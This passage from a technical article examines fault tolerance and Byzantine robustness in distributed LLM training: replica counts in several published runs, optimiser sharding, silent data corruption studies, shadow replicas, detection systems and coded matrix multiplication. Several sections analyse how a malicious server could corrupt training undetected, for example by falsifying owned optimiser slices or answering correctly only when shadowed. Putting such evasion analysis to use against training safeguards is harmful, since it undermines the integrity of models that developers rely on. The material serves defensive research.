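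Meta's attention mask slightly limits the effect of a false key. A token can attend only to tokens in the same document, so the false key does not directly affect other documents packed into the same text. In the backward pass, however, the workers add up their gradients for all the keys and values, and a malicious worker can add false values to any part of that sum.

There are therefore eight separate replicas, each with 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers. Four bad servers out of 2,048, one in each of four replicas, are enough to spoil half the replicas. If bad servers are placed at random, the expected share of spoiled replicas reaches half when about 0.27% of servers are bad, which is between five and six machines. Krum loses its guarantee at three spoiled replicas, because its condition $n \geq 2f+3$ allows only two bad vectors among eight. With a single bad server, the smallest possible robustness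 constant is 1/6, about 21 times its value in the 128-replica layout.

The number of replicas fell because Meta kept the batch at about 16 million tokens, which is 2,048 texts of the shorter length but only 128 of the longer. Chu and colleagues prefer to give each replica at least 16 texts, one for each position in the pipeline, because otherwise too many chips sit idle. At 16 texts each, 2,048 texts are enough for 128 replicas, and 128 texts are enough for eight. Under this rule, buying more chips would not produce more copies to compare unless the batch also grew or the pipeline became shorter.

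### Two copies of each expert in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its layout leaves far fewer copies of most of the network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 2,048 H800 GPUs, eight to a server, with 16-way pipeline parallelism, 64-way expert parallelism over eight servers, and no tensor parallelism.

Each pipeline position therefore had 2,048 / 16 = 128 GPUs. The attention parameters were not divided within a stage, so all 128 GPUs held a copy of them. Each layer's experts were spread over 64 GPUs, so there were two copies of every expert. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, lists these two counts separately, as the degrees of data parallelism and expert data parallelism.

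The 128 copies of the attention parameters are less useful for comparison than they look, because the experts connect them. Each GPU in a group of 64 processes its own text. For every token, the router picks eight experts, hosted on at most four servers.

Suppose one host returns false outputs. If the load is even, at most one token in eight goes to that host in any one layer. But a GPU processes thousands of tokens, so in practice all 64 GPUs send it some and receive false activations in return. Attention in later layers mixes the affected tokens with others from the same text. By the end of the backward pass, the attention gradients of all 64 workers can be wrong, although 63 of them are honest. In that case, one bad GPU out of 2,048 has corrupted half of the 128 attention gradients, and a median needs more than half of them to be good.

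If the same 64 pipelines share experts at every stage, the run consists of two blocks of 1,024 GPUs (128 servers) each, and errors from one bad server stay within its block. If the groups changed from stage to stage, the errors could reach both blocks.

The experts' own gradients come in pairs, so there is no majority to show which gradient is false. The median of two numbers is their mean, so a correct value of 1.0 and a false value of −9.2 give −4.1. Krum needs at least five vectors to handle one bad one. The denominator of $f/(n-2f)$ is zero when $n$ is 2 and $f$ is 1, so no rule can give any guarantee.

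If both blocks processed the same texts, as in the voting schemes, a difference between their two gradients would still reveal an error, but not which block had made it. Processing the same texts would also halve the amount of new text per step. For an exact comparison, the blocks would need to add numbers in the same order, since Chu and colleagues point out that computers round differently when the order changes. When the blocks process different texts, as in normal training, only an error larger than the sampling noise stands out.

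DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds texts into the pipeline from both ends. This requires two copies of the parameters, which puts each expert in four places instead of two. But texts travelling in either direction pass through the same GPUs, so a bad server can corrupt both streams, and the extra copies do not provide an independent check.

### Newer layouts

Expert parallelism can leave more copies than this. SK Telecom trained A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 512 B200 GPUs in 64 servers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists eight pipeline positions and 8-way expert parallelism, with each expert group confined to one server and no tensor parallelism. That makes 512 / (8 × 8) = 8 copies of each expert. A bad host directly affects only the eight GPUs in its server. If the pipelines run from server to server in step, each replica spans eight servers,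 and a bad host spoils only one replica. An adversary would then need four of the 64 servers, each in a different replica, to spoil half the replicas.

SK Telecom chose this layout for speed and memory. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) compares two arrangements for the preceding model on 64 servers. Switching from 32-way expert and 8-way pipeline parallelism to 8-way expert and 16-way pipeline parallelism raised the speed per GPU from about 95 to 261 trillion operations per second. If each server held eight GPUs, the switch also raised the number of copies from two to four. The B200's larger memory then let SK Telecom halve the pipeline length for A.X K2, which again doubles the number of copies on the same number of GPUs.

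At the other extreme, *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run for GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters. Of its 64 GB300 GPUs, 32 generated text and 32 trained the model. Fitting the model in memory took all 32 training GPUs, so there was no second replica to compare with. Context parallelism split each text among four workers that held the same attention parameters, but there was only one copy of each expert.

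| Run | Servers | Separate replicas | Servers per replica | Well-placed servers that spoil half | Random share that spoils half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, short texts | 2,048 | 128 | 16 | 64 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3, long texts | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 4 | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 2 | 128 | 1 | 0.54% |
| A.X K2 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.2, training side | 8 | 1 | 8 | One spoils the only replica | Not applicable |

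The author calculated the last four columns. For DeepSeek-V3 and A.X K2, a replica means a block of servers that exchange tokens through the same experts.

### Servers and racks

A tensor-parallel group usually sits inside one server, where NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs, carries its traffic, so it makes sense to count servers. Chu and colleagues explain that Meta stopped at eight-way tensor parallelism because a larger group would have had to use the slower network between servers. DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, which makes tensor parallelism inefficient.

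An intruder who takes over a server therefore usually controls a whole tensor-parallel group, while a hardware fault may affect only one chip in it. This makes little difference to the number of spoiled replicas. If bad chips are scattered at random over Llama 3's 128-GPU replicas, half the replicas are spoiled when about 0.54% of the chips are bad. That is about 88 chips, almost the same as the 87 servers calculated above.

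Newer hardware extends the fast connection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems join 72 GPUs by NVLink, with four GPUs in each server, so an eight-way tensor-parallel group spans two servers. Large expert-parallel groups also fit in one rack. NVIDIA's Megatron Core benchmarks include DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of these GPUs with four pipeline positions and 64-way expert parallelism, which leaves one copy of each expert and spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in 16 servers. This was a speed test, not a full training run, but it shows that a faster connection can make a layout with no duplicate experts practical. A bad server's output can then reach workers in many other servers in its rack at every layer.

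### Sums hide the individual gradients

Even when a run keeps 128 replicas, standard training software doesn't collect their individual gradients in one place for comparison. *OSDP* (2022), a paper on dividing models among data-parallel workers, breaks the usual all-reduce into the same two steps that sequence parallelism uses: reduce-scatter, which gives each worker the summed gradient for one slice of the parameters, and all-gather, which gives every worker all the slices.

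Suppose four replicas have gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −9 for the same parameter. The worker responsible for that parameter receives only their sum, −6, which is also what it would receive if all four replicas had correctly computed −1.5. No worker has all four values, so none can compute their median, 0.95. Llama 3's training used reduce-scatter between replicas, so its 128 copies fail the separate-vectors condition.

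Some systems add gradients together even earlier. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) describes a layout in which the GPUs of one server first sum their gradients and split the result among themselves. An all-reduce then combines these sums across servers. A false gradient from one GPU is therefore mixed with those of its neighbours before it leaves the server.

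Engineers could replace the sum with an exchange in which each worker receives all 128 versions of its slice and takes their median. For Llama 3, a GPU's shard has about 3.2 billion parameters, and one slice has about 25 million. Each GPU would therefore receive roughly 3.2 billion numbers, or 13 gigabytes at four bytes each. A common form of reduce-scatter, which passes partial sums around a ring, already moves about the same amount per GPU.

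The full exchange sends far more data across the upper levels of the network than a ring does, because every worker sends to every other. In a ring, each worker sends only to its neighbour, and most neighbours can be close together. Meta's cluster had only a seventh of full capacity between its groups of 3,072 GPUs, and a 16,384-GPU run needs at least six such groups. Workers would also need space for the separate versions, although they could need less by processing them in portions.

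The median and the trimmed mean would work slice by slice in this scheme. Krum needs distances between whole vectors, so each worker would have to compute part of every distance from its own slice, and the workers would have to add the parts together. All three methods still depend on the worker that receives a slice to apply the rule honestly.

### One owner for each updated slice

That trust matters because of how large runs store the optimiser's data. In ordinary data parallelism, every worker makes the same update, so their new parameters can be compared, but the duplication takes a lot of memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on eight GPUs. Each GPU needs 140 gigabytes if they divide everything among them, and 1,120 gigabytes if each keeps a complete copy.

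ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) and fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) remove the duplicates. ZeRO-1 divides the optimiser's data among workers, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 and FSDP in its full form divide the parameters too. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), an overview of communication in language models, ZeRO-2 performs the update between the two halves of the all-reduce. Each worker updates its slice after the reduce-scatter, and the all-gather then sends the new parameter values to the other workers.

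So only one worker updates each slice. DeepSeek-V3 used ZeRO-1. Meta switched between ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 based on the number of texts per replica, and its stated rule implies that the 128-replica layout used ZeRO-2. A.X K2's optimiser also divided its data among the data-parallel workers.

This weakens the reassuring case of one bad server among Llama 3's 128 replicas. The server could compute correct activations and gradients, then write false values into the slices it owns, which total about 198 million parameters across its eight GPUs if the division is even. All-gather would deliver the false values to all 128 replicas, so comparing the replicas afterwards would reveal no difference. Robust aggregation of gradients would not help either, because the error enters after aggregation. To catch the error, a second worker would have to keep the same optimiser data and repeat the update, which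 is the duplication that ZeRO removes.

For optimisers such as Muon, which work on whole matrices, one worker may own even more of a layer. *MatrixFSDP* (2026) assigns complete matrices to single owners to avoid reassembling them for each update. Every worker contributes its full gradient, but only the owner receives the sum.

Hybrid sharding is an exception to single ownership. It divides the parameters and optimiser data among the workers in a group and repeats the arrangement in other groups, so each slice has one owner per group. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,048 B300 GPUs in groups of 128, which makes 16 groups and therefore 16 owners for each slice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run with six groups of ten servers.

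All the owners of a slice apply the same summed gradient to the same old values, so their new values should match exactly. With 16 owners, a majority vote could identify one that made a false update. It could not detect a false gradient already in the sum, because every owner would apply it in the same way. Developers are also unlikely to keep the duplication for its own sake. *SS-HSDP* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of hybrid sharding, lists the repeated weights and optimiser data among the overheads of the existing software.

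## Faulty chips in tensor-parallel training: the Amazon and Harvard study

The replica counts above assume that one bad server ruins every gradient in its replica. An attacker might manage that, but a faulty chip gets only some of its numbers wrong, and only some of the time. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage such chips do to a tensor-parallel model. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns wrong results without any error signal.

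These faults are rare on any one chip but occur regularly in large runs. Meta traced six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training to silent corruption, or about one every nine days. Ma and colleagues report that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

Researchers usually simulate such faults by altering numbers in a healthy machine. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that they do this because training on faulty hardware is rarely feasible and difficult to control. Ma and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon Web Services had access to hardware that was actually faulty.

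### Fifteen faulty servers and their twins

A cloud provider lent the researchers 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent corruption. The provider tests each server after installation and again whenever a customer returns it. The tests cover communication, arithmetic and a short language-model training run with known results. Some of the 15 had passed at first and failed only after customers had used them for training.

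Ma and colleagues paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained identical models on both at the same time. Rounding depends on the order of operations, so they used the XLA compiler to fix that order and confirmed that all their healthy servers produced exactly the same results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from a hardware error.

The models resembled the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tensor parallelism split each one across all the chips in a server. Each server therefore held one complete replica, and its chips had no duplicate slices to compare. To create a duplicate, the experimenters had to use a second server for each one they studied.

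### Comparing before the sum

The most detailed experiment compared the servers within every layer, an arrangement Ma and colleagues call lock-step parallelism. Each chip on the faulty server is paired with the chip in the same position on the healthy server, which has the same slice of the model and the same input. After each attention or feed-forward block, the healthy server compares the two chips' partial results and overwrites the faulty chip's values with the correct ones, so that errors don't carry into the next block. The backward pass works the same way with activation gradients.

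The comparison has to come before the chips add up their partial results. In the earlier two-chip example, chip 2 should have contributed −1 but produced 7. Before the sum, chip 1 matches its counterpart on a healthy server, with 3 on both, while chip 2 has 7 and its counterpart has −1, which points to chip 2. After the sum, both chips on the faulty server hold 10 and both on the healthy one hold 2, so either chip could be faulty. These models used sequence parallelism, so chip 2's error would also end up in the parts of the text that other chips hold.

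The checking slowed training and used so much memory that Ma and colleagues halved the model to 16 layers and cut the batch from 256 texts to 16. It also seems to have suppressed some of the faults, probably because chips wait during comparisons and these defects appear more often under heavy load. One server, Node 14, rarely made errors in 4,000 steps of lock-step training, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the servers synchronised only once per step. The lock-step error rates may therefore be too low.

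### Large errors in a few numbers

The first measure is the share of elements that differ between twins:

$$\text{mismatch frequency} = \frac{\text{number of differing elements}}{t\,b\,s\,h},$$

where $t$, $b$, $s$ and $h$ are again the number of chips, the number of texts, their length and the layer's width. With one text of 4,096 tokens and a width of 4,096, each chip's partial result has about 16.8 million elements.

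On the worst server, Node 11, an average of 2.89% of the elements were wrong after attention in the forward pass, or about 485,000 per chip and block. Three servers made no errors in this experiment. Node 15 had errors only in the feed-forward backward pass, at a frequency of $7.39 \times 10^{-15}$, which works out to a handful of wrong numbers in the whole run. Errors also came in bursts. Nodes 7 and 14 made none most of the time, and Nodes 10 and 11 made unusually many in their first few steps.

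The second measure is the average size of the error in the incorrect elements, relative to their correct values. In Node 11's forward attention, the worst average error was 318 times the correct value. In Node 9's backward pass, it reached about ten trillion times, although a relative error can be enormous just because the correct value is close to zero.

To see what such errors do to a gradient, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting individual blocks. They trained the full 32-layer model with a batch of 256 and copied the healthy server's parameters to the faulty one after each step. Errors could therefore build up within a step but not from one step to the next. With $g'_j$ as the faulty server's weight gradient at step $j$ and $g_j$ as the correct one, they recorded

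$$\max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j - g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_j \rVert}.$$

The highest value on any server was 0.051, so the error never exceeded 5.1% of the length of the true gradient.

| Server | Wrong elements (attention, forward pass) | Worst average relative error (attention, forward pass) | Worst gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 3 | None | None | Below 0.001% |
| Node 4 | $3.79 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.95 | 1.9% |
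| Node 9 | $1.10 \times 10^{-5}$ | 119 | 1.7% |
| Node 10 | $4.78 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| Node 11 | $2.89 \times 10^{-2}$ | 318 | 5.1% |
| Node 14 | $6.48 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.12 | 3.7% |

The number of wrong elements predicts the gradient error poorly. Node 14 got about one element in 15 billion wrong under lock-step, yet its gradient error was almost four times that of Node 10, which got one in 200 wrong. Part of the gap may come from lock-step suppressing Node 14's faults.

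A robust rule that compared replicas on different texts would probably miss an error of 5%, which sampling noise could easily hide.

### The same loss with different weights

Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate by training each pair for 2,500 steps without correction. Every faulty server's loss curve coincided with the healthy server's, but its weights moved steadily away from the healthy server's weights. On Node 13, this began only after step 450, when its first error occurred.

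Most of the faulty servers drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only starts the drift and that training then amplifies it. They also conclude that the models converged to different optima, but the experiment can't support this, because the models were still far from convergence after 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step learning-rate schedule. Drift also doesn't necessarily mean damage, since a harmless change such as reordering the training texts leads to different weights too.

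Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a particular task, gave a clearer test of quality. On each server, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty servers were about as accurate as the healthy server's. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension set, the healthy server's model scored 90.8%, and the models from 14 of the 15 faulty servers scored between 89.7% and 90.8%.

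The exception was Node 6, whose model scored zero. The loss jumped partway through training on Nodes 4, 6 and 7 and then settled, but on Node 6 it jumped again near the end. Mistral-7B scored 56.3% before fine-tuning, so the fault destroyed an ability the model already had. The paper's discussion mentions only this failure, but its full results show that Node 6 also produced a model with zero accuracy on RACE, a set of English exam questions. In total, two of the 90 models trained on faulty servers scored zero.

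Ma and colleagues also counted how often models trained on faulty servers gave different answers from the model trained on the healthy server. For comparison, they retrained on a healthy server with the texts in a different order, and they report that faults caused no more disagreement than reordering did. This is true for most of their results but not for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Reordering changed 14.6% of the ScienceQA answers, and six faulty servers changed more, up to 21.5%.

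The loss is an unreliable sign of faults like these. Node 10 corrupted activations and gradients throughout the experiments without any visible effect on its loss. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss moved by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

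### How far one server can stand for a large run

The experiments ran on single servers and used only tensor parallelism. Ma and colleagues point out that the effects are more visible when a faulty server holds the whole model. In a large run, averaging over many healthy replicas would dilute the error. But a single server cannot show how an error spreads through a pipeline, where later layers may amplify it. The results therefore don't give an upper or lower limit on the effects in a run on thousands of chips.

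The study's results are even less informative about an attacker. A defective chip makes untargeted errors at unpredictable times. An attacker could add a 5% error in the same direction at every step, and Karimireddy and colleagues showed for data-parallel training that such small biases add up. The attacker could also choose when to add errors, and the failure on CosmosQA suggests that the last steps of training would be an effective time.

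Accidental faults can do more harm when training is less stable. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (2025), Pei, Lausen and Karypis, three of the same researchers, trained a smaller model on 12 faulty servers, combining tensor and data parallelism within a single server. At a low learning rate (the step size of each update), the worst server's final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy server's. At a rate ten times higher, the healthy server reached a lower loss than at either of the other two rates tried, but training on one faulty server diverged. Developers who raise the learning rate to speed up training may therefore make it less tolerant of faults.

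One server trained the standard model without error, but it began to produce NaN ("not a number") values, the result of invalid arithmetic, on a model with layers almost three times as wide. Skipping the affected steps did not stop training from diverging. All the runs limited the overall length of the gradient, a common precaution, but this did not prevent the divergence at the high learning rate either. Pei, Lausen and Karypis explain that one huge false entry can still change the gradient's direction after the whole vector has been shortened.

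### A shadow replica

Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on the matrix multiplications, but these missed most of the faults, and they concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect them. They propose adding one extra data-parallel replica, called the shadow, which at each step processes the same batch as one of the other replicas. The two gradients should be identical, so any difference reveals a fault in one of the two replicas, including a fault that has spread from chip to chip through a wrong activation or partial result.

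Ma and colleagues don't report how much hardware a shadow adds, but it can be calculated from the number of replicas. For Llama 3's layout with 128 replicas, a shadow would take 16 more servers, an increase of 0.8%, whereas duplicating the whole run would take 2,048 more. In the long-text layout, which has eight replicas of 256 servers each, the increase is 12.5%. DeepSeek-V3's two blocks would need a third, an increase of 50%. If the available hardware holds only one copy of the model, a shadow duplicates the whole run.

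The saving comes from checking only part of the work. If the shadow picks among 128 replicas at random, it takes 128 steps on average to find a server that makes an error at every step, and 12,800 steps to find one that makes an error in one step out of 100. Full duplication would catch either server at its first error. Real faults can be much rarer. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each of their defective GPUs, some GPUs failed every time and others only about once in 100 million replays.

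The proposal also has gaps that matter more for an attack than for a fault. If the shadow and its target disagreed, engineers would have to repeat the step on a third replica to learn which was wrong. The shadow starts each step from the same parameters as its target, so it would inherit a false parameter update and the comparison would not reveal it. An attacker who controlled a server could have it return correct gradients whenever they knew it was being shadowed, so the choice of target would have to stay secret until the server had committed to its gradient.

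### Detection in runs on thousands of GPUs

Engineers at ByteDance have since built similar comparisons into training on many servers. Their system, SDCHunter, described by Zheng and colleagues, needs no extra replica. When engineers notice an anomaly such as a jump in the loss, SDCHunter reloads the latest saved copy of the model, splits the existing replicas into two halves and gives both halves the same batches. It then compares short fingerprints of the data passed between pipeline stages, which slows training by about 3%.

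SDCHunter checks every boundary between stages, so it can find where the two halves first disagree and avoid flagging a healthy stage that only received a wrong activation. Engineers can then remove the affected replica and resume training while they search that replica for the faulty GPU. ByteDance has used the system to deal with 40 incidents. However, someone has to notice a problem first, so a fault like Node 10's, which left the loss unchanged, might never trigger a check.

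A second ByteDance system, AEGIS, checks for faults continuously. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, and that it slowed runs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. Most of the incidents had triggered none of the training software's own alarms. AEGIS found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, whereas Meta's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million, assuming all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout the 54 days. The hardware and methods differ, but one would expect this gap if Meta counted only the faults that stopped its run.

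AEGIS combines checksums with recomputation that many training runs already do. To save memory, a GPU often discards activations after the forward pass and computes them again when the backward pass needs them. AEGIS fingerprints the activations both times and compares the fingerprints. This gives a second result even where no other chip holds the same slice. The comparison works because the faults that Lei and colleagues saw were intermittent. In one test, they ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU and got a wrong result only once. A malicious worker could pass the check by giving the same false answer both times.

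## Checksums and codes for a split matrix multiplication

A shadow replica finds faults by repeating all of another replica's work. A tensor-parallel group can check itself with less hardware because most of its work is matrix multiplication, which is linear. Multiplying an input by the sum of two matrices gives the sum of the two separate products, so one extra worker that holds the sum of several slices can check all of them at once. Researchers call this coded computation because it uses the same principle as the codes that correct errors on disks and radio links.

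### Two extra workers

Suppose engineers cut a weight matrix into two slices of the same shape, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Two workers multiply their slices by the same input $x$, and the honest answers are $W_1x = 5$ and $W_2x = -2$. (Papers on coding write the weights before the input. This is the cut that Megatron-LM makes in the first matrix of a feed-forward block, where each chip produces different entries of the output.)

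A third worker holds $W_1 + W_2$ and returns 3. If worker 2 returns 1 when it should return −2, the first two answers add up to 6 instead of 3, so at least one answer must be wrong. The mismatch doesn't reveal which one, because it would also occur if worker 1's correct answer were 2 or worker 3's were 6.

A fourth worker holds $W_1 + 2W_2$ and returns 1. The group can now test each explanation:

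- If worker 1 lied, $W_1x$ must be 3 − 1 = 2, and worker 4 should have returned 2 + 2 = 4.
- If worker 2 lied, $W_2x$ must be 3 − 5 = −2, and worker 4 should have returned 5 − 4 = 1, as it did.
- If worker 3 lied, worker 4 should have returned 5 + 2 = 7.
- If worker 4 lied, worker 3 should have returned 6.

Only a lie by worker 2 fits the other answers, and the group also recovers the correct value, −2.

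With more slices, a short calculation replaces this search. Let one parity worker hold the sum of all slices and return $p$, and let a second hold $W_1 + 2W_2 + 3W_3 + \cdots$ and return $q$. If $y_i$ is the answer from worker $i$, the group computes

$$D_1 = \sum_i y_i - p, \qquad D_2 = \sum_i i\,y_i - q.$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are both zero when every worker is honest. If worker $j$ alone adds an error $e$, then $D_1 = e$ and $D_2 = je$, so dividing $D_2$ by $D_1$ gives the worker's number. In the example, $D_1 = 3$ and $D_2 = 6$, which points to worker 2 and an error of 3.

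In general, $r$ parity workers can detect up to $r$ false answers or correct up to $r/2$, rounded down. With suitable multipliers, any $k$ of the $k + r$ answers determine the rest. Two different sets of consistent answers must therefore differ in at least $r + 1$ places, so changing up to $r$ answers can't turn the true set into another consistent one. If at most $r/2$ answers are false, the true set is the consistent set closest to the reported answers. Codes with this property are called maximum distance separable (MDS).

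| Arrangement for eight slices | Workers | False answers it can always detect | False answers it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parity worker | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Two parity workers | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Two copies of each slice | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Three copies of each slice | 24 | 2 | 1 |

Two parity workers give the same guarantee as three full copies, but add 25% to the hardware instead of 200%. The guarantee for copies is weak because workers with the same slice could return the same wrong answer.

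The last two columns are alternatives, and colluding workers can fool a group that uses its parity workers for correction. Suppose workers 1 and 3 each add 1 to their answers. Then $D_1$ is 2 and $D_2$ is 1 + 3 = 4, so the ratio $D_2/D_1$ is 2, and the group changes honest worker 2's correct answer while accepting both false ones.

Accidental errors are unlikely to form such a pattern. *A Unified Coded Deep Neural Network Training Strategy* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2018) proves that if errors are random, $r$ parity workers can correct $r - 1$ wrong answers with probability 1. Eight parity workers could thus correct seven random errors, but only four wrong answers from colluding attackers.

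### CodeNet

Training multiplies each weight matrix twice and then changes it. The forward pass computes $Wx$. The backward pass computes $\delta^{\top}W$, where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $Wx$. The update, for plain SGD with step size $\eta$, is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\delta x^{\top}.$$

Sanghamitra Dutta, Pulkit Grover and their collaborators, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a code that protects all three steps. In the version that Dutta, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *CodeNet*, describe, the workers form a grid, and each holds one block of the matrix. Correcting one error takes two extra rows and two extra columns of parity workers. For a grid of two by two, the workers hold

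$$\begin{bmatrix} W_{00} & W_{01} & W_{00}+W_{01} & W_{00}+2W_{01}\\ W_{10} & W_{11} & W_{10}+W_{11} & W_{10}+2W_{11}\\ W_{00}+W_{10} & W_{01}+W_{11} & & \\ W_{00}-W_{10} & W_{01}-W_{11} & & \end{bmatrix}.$$

The forward pass uses the first two columns. The workers in each row add their partial results with an all-reduce, which gives the two halves of $Wx$, their sum and their difference. The group checks these four results and, if one is wrong, computes the correct value from the others. The check identifies the row but not the worker responsible, so every worker in that row discards its block and rebuilds it from blocks elsewhere in the grid. The backward pass does the same with the first two rows, adding down the columns.

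For the update, each worker needs only its own portions of $\delta$ and $x$. The worker that holds $W_{00} + 2W_{01}$ receives $\delta_0$ and the combination $x_0 + 2x_1$, and computes

$$W_{00} + 2W_{01} - \eta\,\delta_0 (x_0 + 2x_1)^{\top} = (W_{00} - \eta\,\delta_0 x_0^{\top}) + 2\,(W_{01} - \eta\,\delta_0 x_1^{\top}).$$

The right side is exactly the combination of the two updated blocks, so the group encodes the matrices only once, before training. After that, it encodes only vectors, which takes much less computation.

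The parity workers update their own blocks, so they also hold an independent record of what the weights should be. If a worker falsifies its update, its next output will be inconsistent with theirs.

Dutta and colleagues analyse two kinds of error. In the first, a limited number of workers can return anything, but only in the two multiplications and the update. In the second, any operation can fail on any number of workers, but the errors are random noise. There is no central server, so all the workers run the checks and exchange their findings. If they disagree, or find more errors than they can correct, they reload the last saved copy of the model. Dutta and colleagues assume that the exchange, the saved copy and the initial encoding are free of errors.

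These assumptions suit faulty hardware better than an attacker. A malicious worker could report a disagreement at every layer and keep the group reloading indefinitely, and the procedure cannot identify who is at fault.

Protecting both passes also takes more workers than the two-worker example implies. To correct one error, CodeNet adds $2(m+n)$ workers to a grid of $m$ by $n$. A four-by-two grid therefore grows from eight workers to 20. Two copies of the grid would use 16 workers but only detect the error, and three copies would use 24. For a square grid, CodeNet uses fewer workers than duplication only if the original grid has more than 16. A grid of 64 needs 96 workers in total with CodeNet and 128 with duplication.

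### A test on handwritten digits

Dutta and colleagues trained a three-layer network with about 108 million weights to recognise handwritten digits, using rented Amazon machines. They arranged 20 workers in a five-by-four grid and added 18 parity workers. The machines were working properly, so the researchers inserted errors, giving each worker a 0.03% chance of an error at each multiplication or update. Each error added random values between −5 and 5 to about 0.5% of the worker's stored weights.

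| Protection | Workers | Accuracy | Time for 2,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 38 | 89% | 2,322 seconds |
| Two copies, saving every 20 iterations | 40 | 89% | 14,140 seconds |
| None | 40 | Below 50% | 730 seconds |

CodeNet was about six times as fast as duplication, mostly because it could correct an error and continue, while the duplicated network had to reload. Saving the model every 10 or 30 iterations slowed duplication further.

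This advantage depends on the error rate. With 40 workers and nine vulnerable operations per iteration, the chosen rate produces an error in roughly one iteration in ten. At anything like the incident rate that ByteDance's AEGIS found, reloading would add very little time. The comparison with the unprotected run would then matter more, and CodeNet took 3.2 times as long as that run. Some of the extra time went into correcting errors, so the table doesn't show how much the checks alone would slow a run with few faults.

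### Functions that break the code

The network in that test had a nonlinear function between its layers, which breaks the sums the code relies on. In the first example, the honest answers were 5, −2 and 3, and the first two add up to the third. After ReLU they are 5, 0 and 3, which don't add up, so an honest group would fail the check. CodeNet therefore checks the answers before each nonlinear function and encodes again afterwards.

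A coded version of Megatron-LM's feed-forward block would then have to communicate before the nonlinear function, in addition to the single all-reduce the block normally needs.

The second matrix needs a different code, because each chip multiplies its own input by its own weights before the all-reduce adds the results. In the earlier two-chip example, the inputs were 3 and 1, the weights were 1 and −1, and the correct total was 3 − 1 = 2. A code can mix both factors. Give worker $z$ the input $3 + z$ and the weight $z - 1$, so that it returns

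$$(3+z)(z-1) = z^2 + 2z - 3.$$

The coefficient of $z$ is 2, the total the chips need to compute. The other two coefficients come from multiplying inputs by the wrong weights. Workers numbered 0 to 4 return −3, 0, 5, 12 and 21. Any three correct answers determine the expression. Four answers are enough to detect one wrong answer, and five are enough to correct it.

This is the idea behind MatDot codes, which the Carnegie Mellon group had developed earlier. If each worker can hold only $1/K$ of each matrix, recovering the product takes $2K - 1$ correct answers. Another design, polynomial codes, takes $K^2$ but needs less communication. In the 2018 paper, Dutta and colleagues introduce generalised PolyDot codes, which offer a range of compromises between the two. These codes put unwanted products in the same terms, so there are fewer unknown coefficients. But even the MatDot figure is high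 for a small group. With eight pieces, recovery takes 15 correct answers, and correcting one false answer takes 17 workers, one more than duplication uses.

Attention adds more overhead, because the workers can't encode its matrices before training begins. The network computes these matrices from the text, so the workers would have to encode both factors for every text and check their product before applying softmax, the nonlinear function that turns attention scores into weights. Dutta and colleagues show that their method's overhead becomes negligible if the fourth power of the number of workers is small compared with the width of the layer. Eight workers wouldn't meet this condition for the Llama-style models that Ma and colleagues trained, because eight to the fourth power is 4,096, the full width of those models.

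### Adam and the parity weights

The PolyDot paper covers plain SGD and leaves momentum and Adam to later work. Momentum should be easy to add, because it is a weighted sum of past gradients and the parity workers can keep the same sum. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, isn't linear, because it divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running measure of that entry's size.

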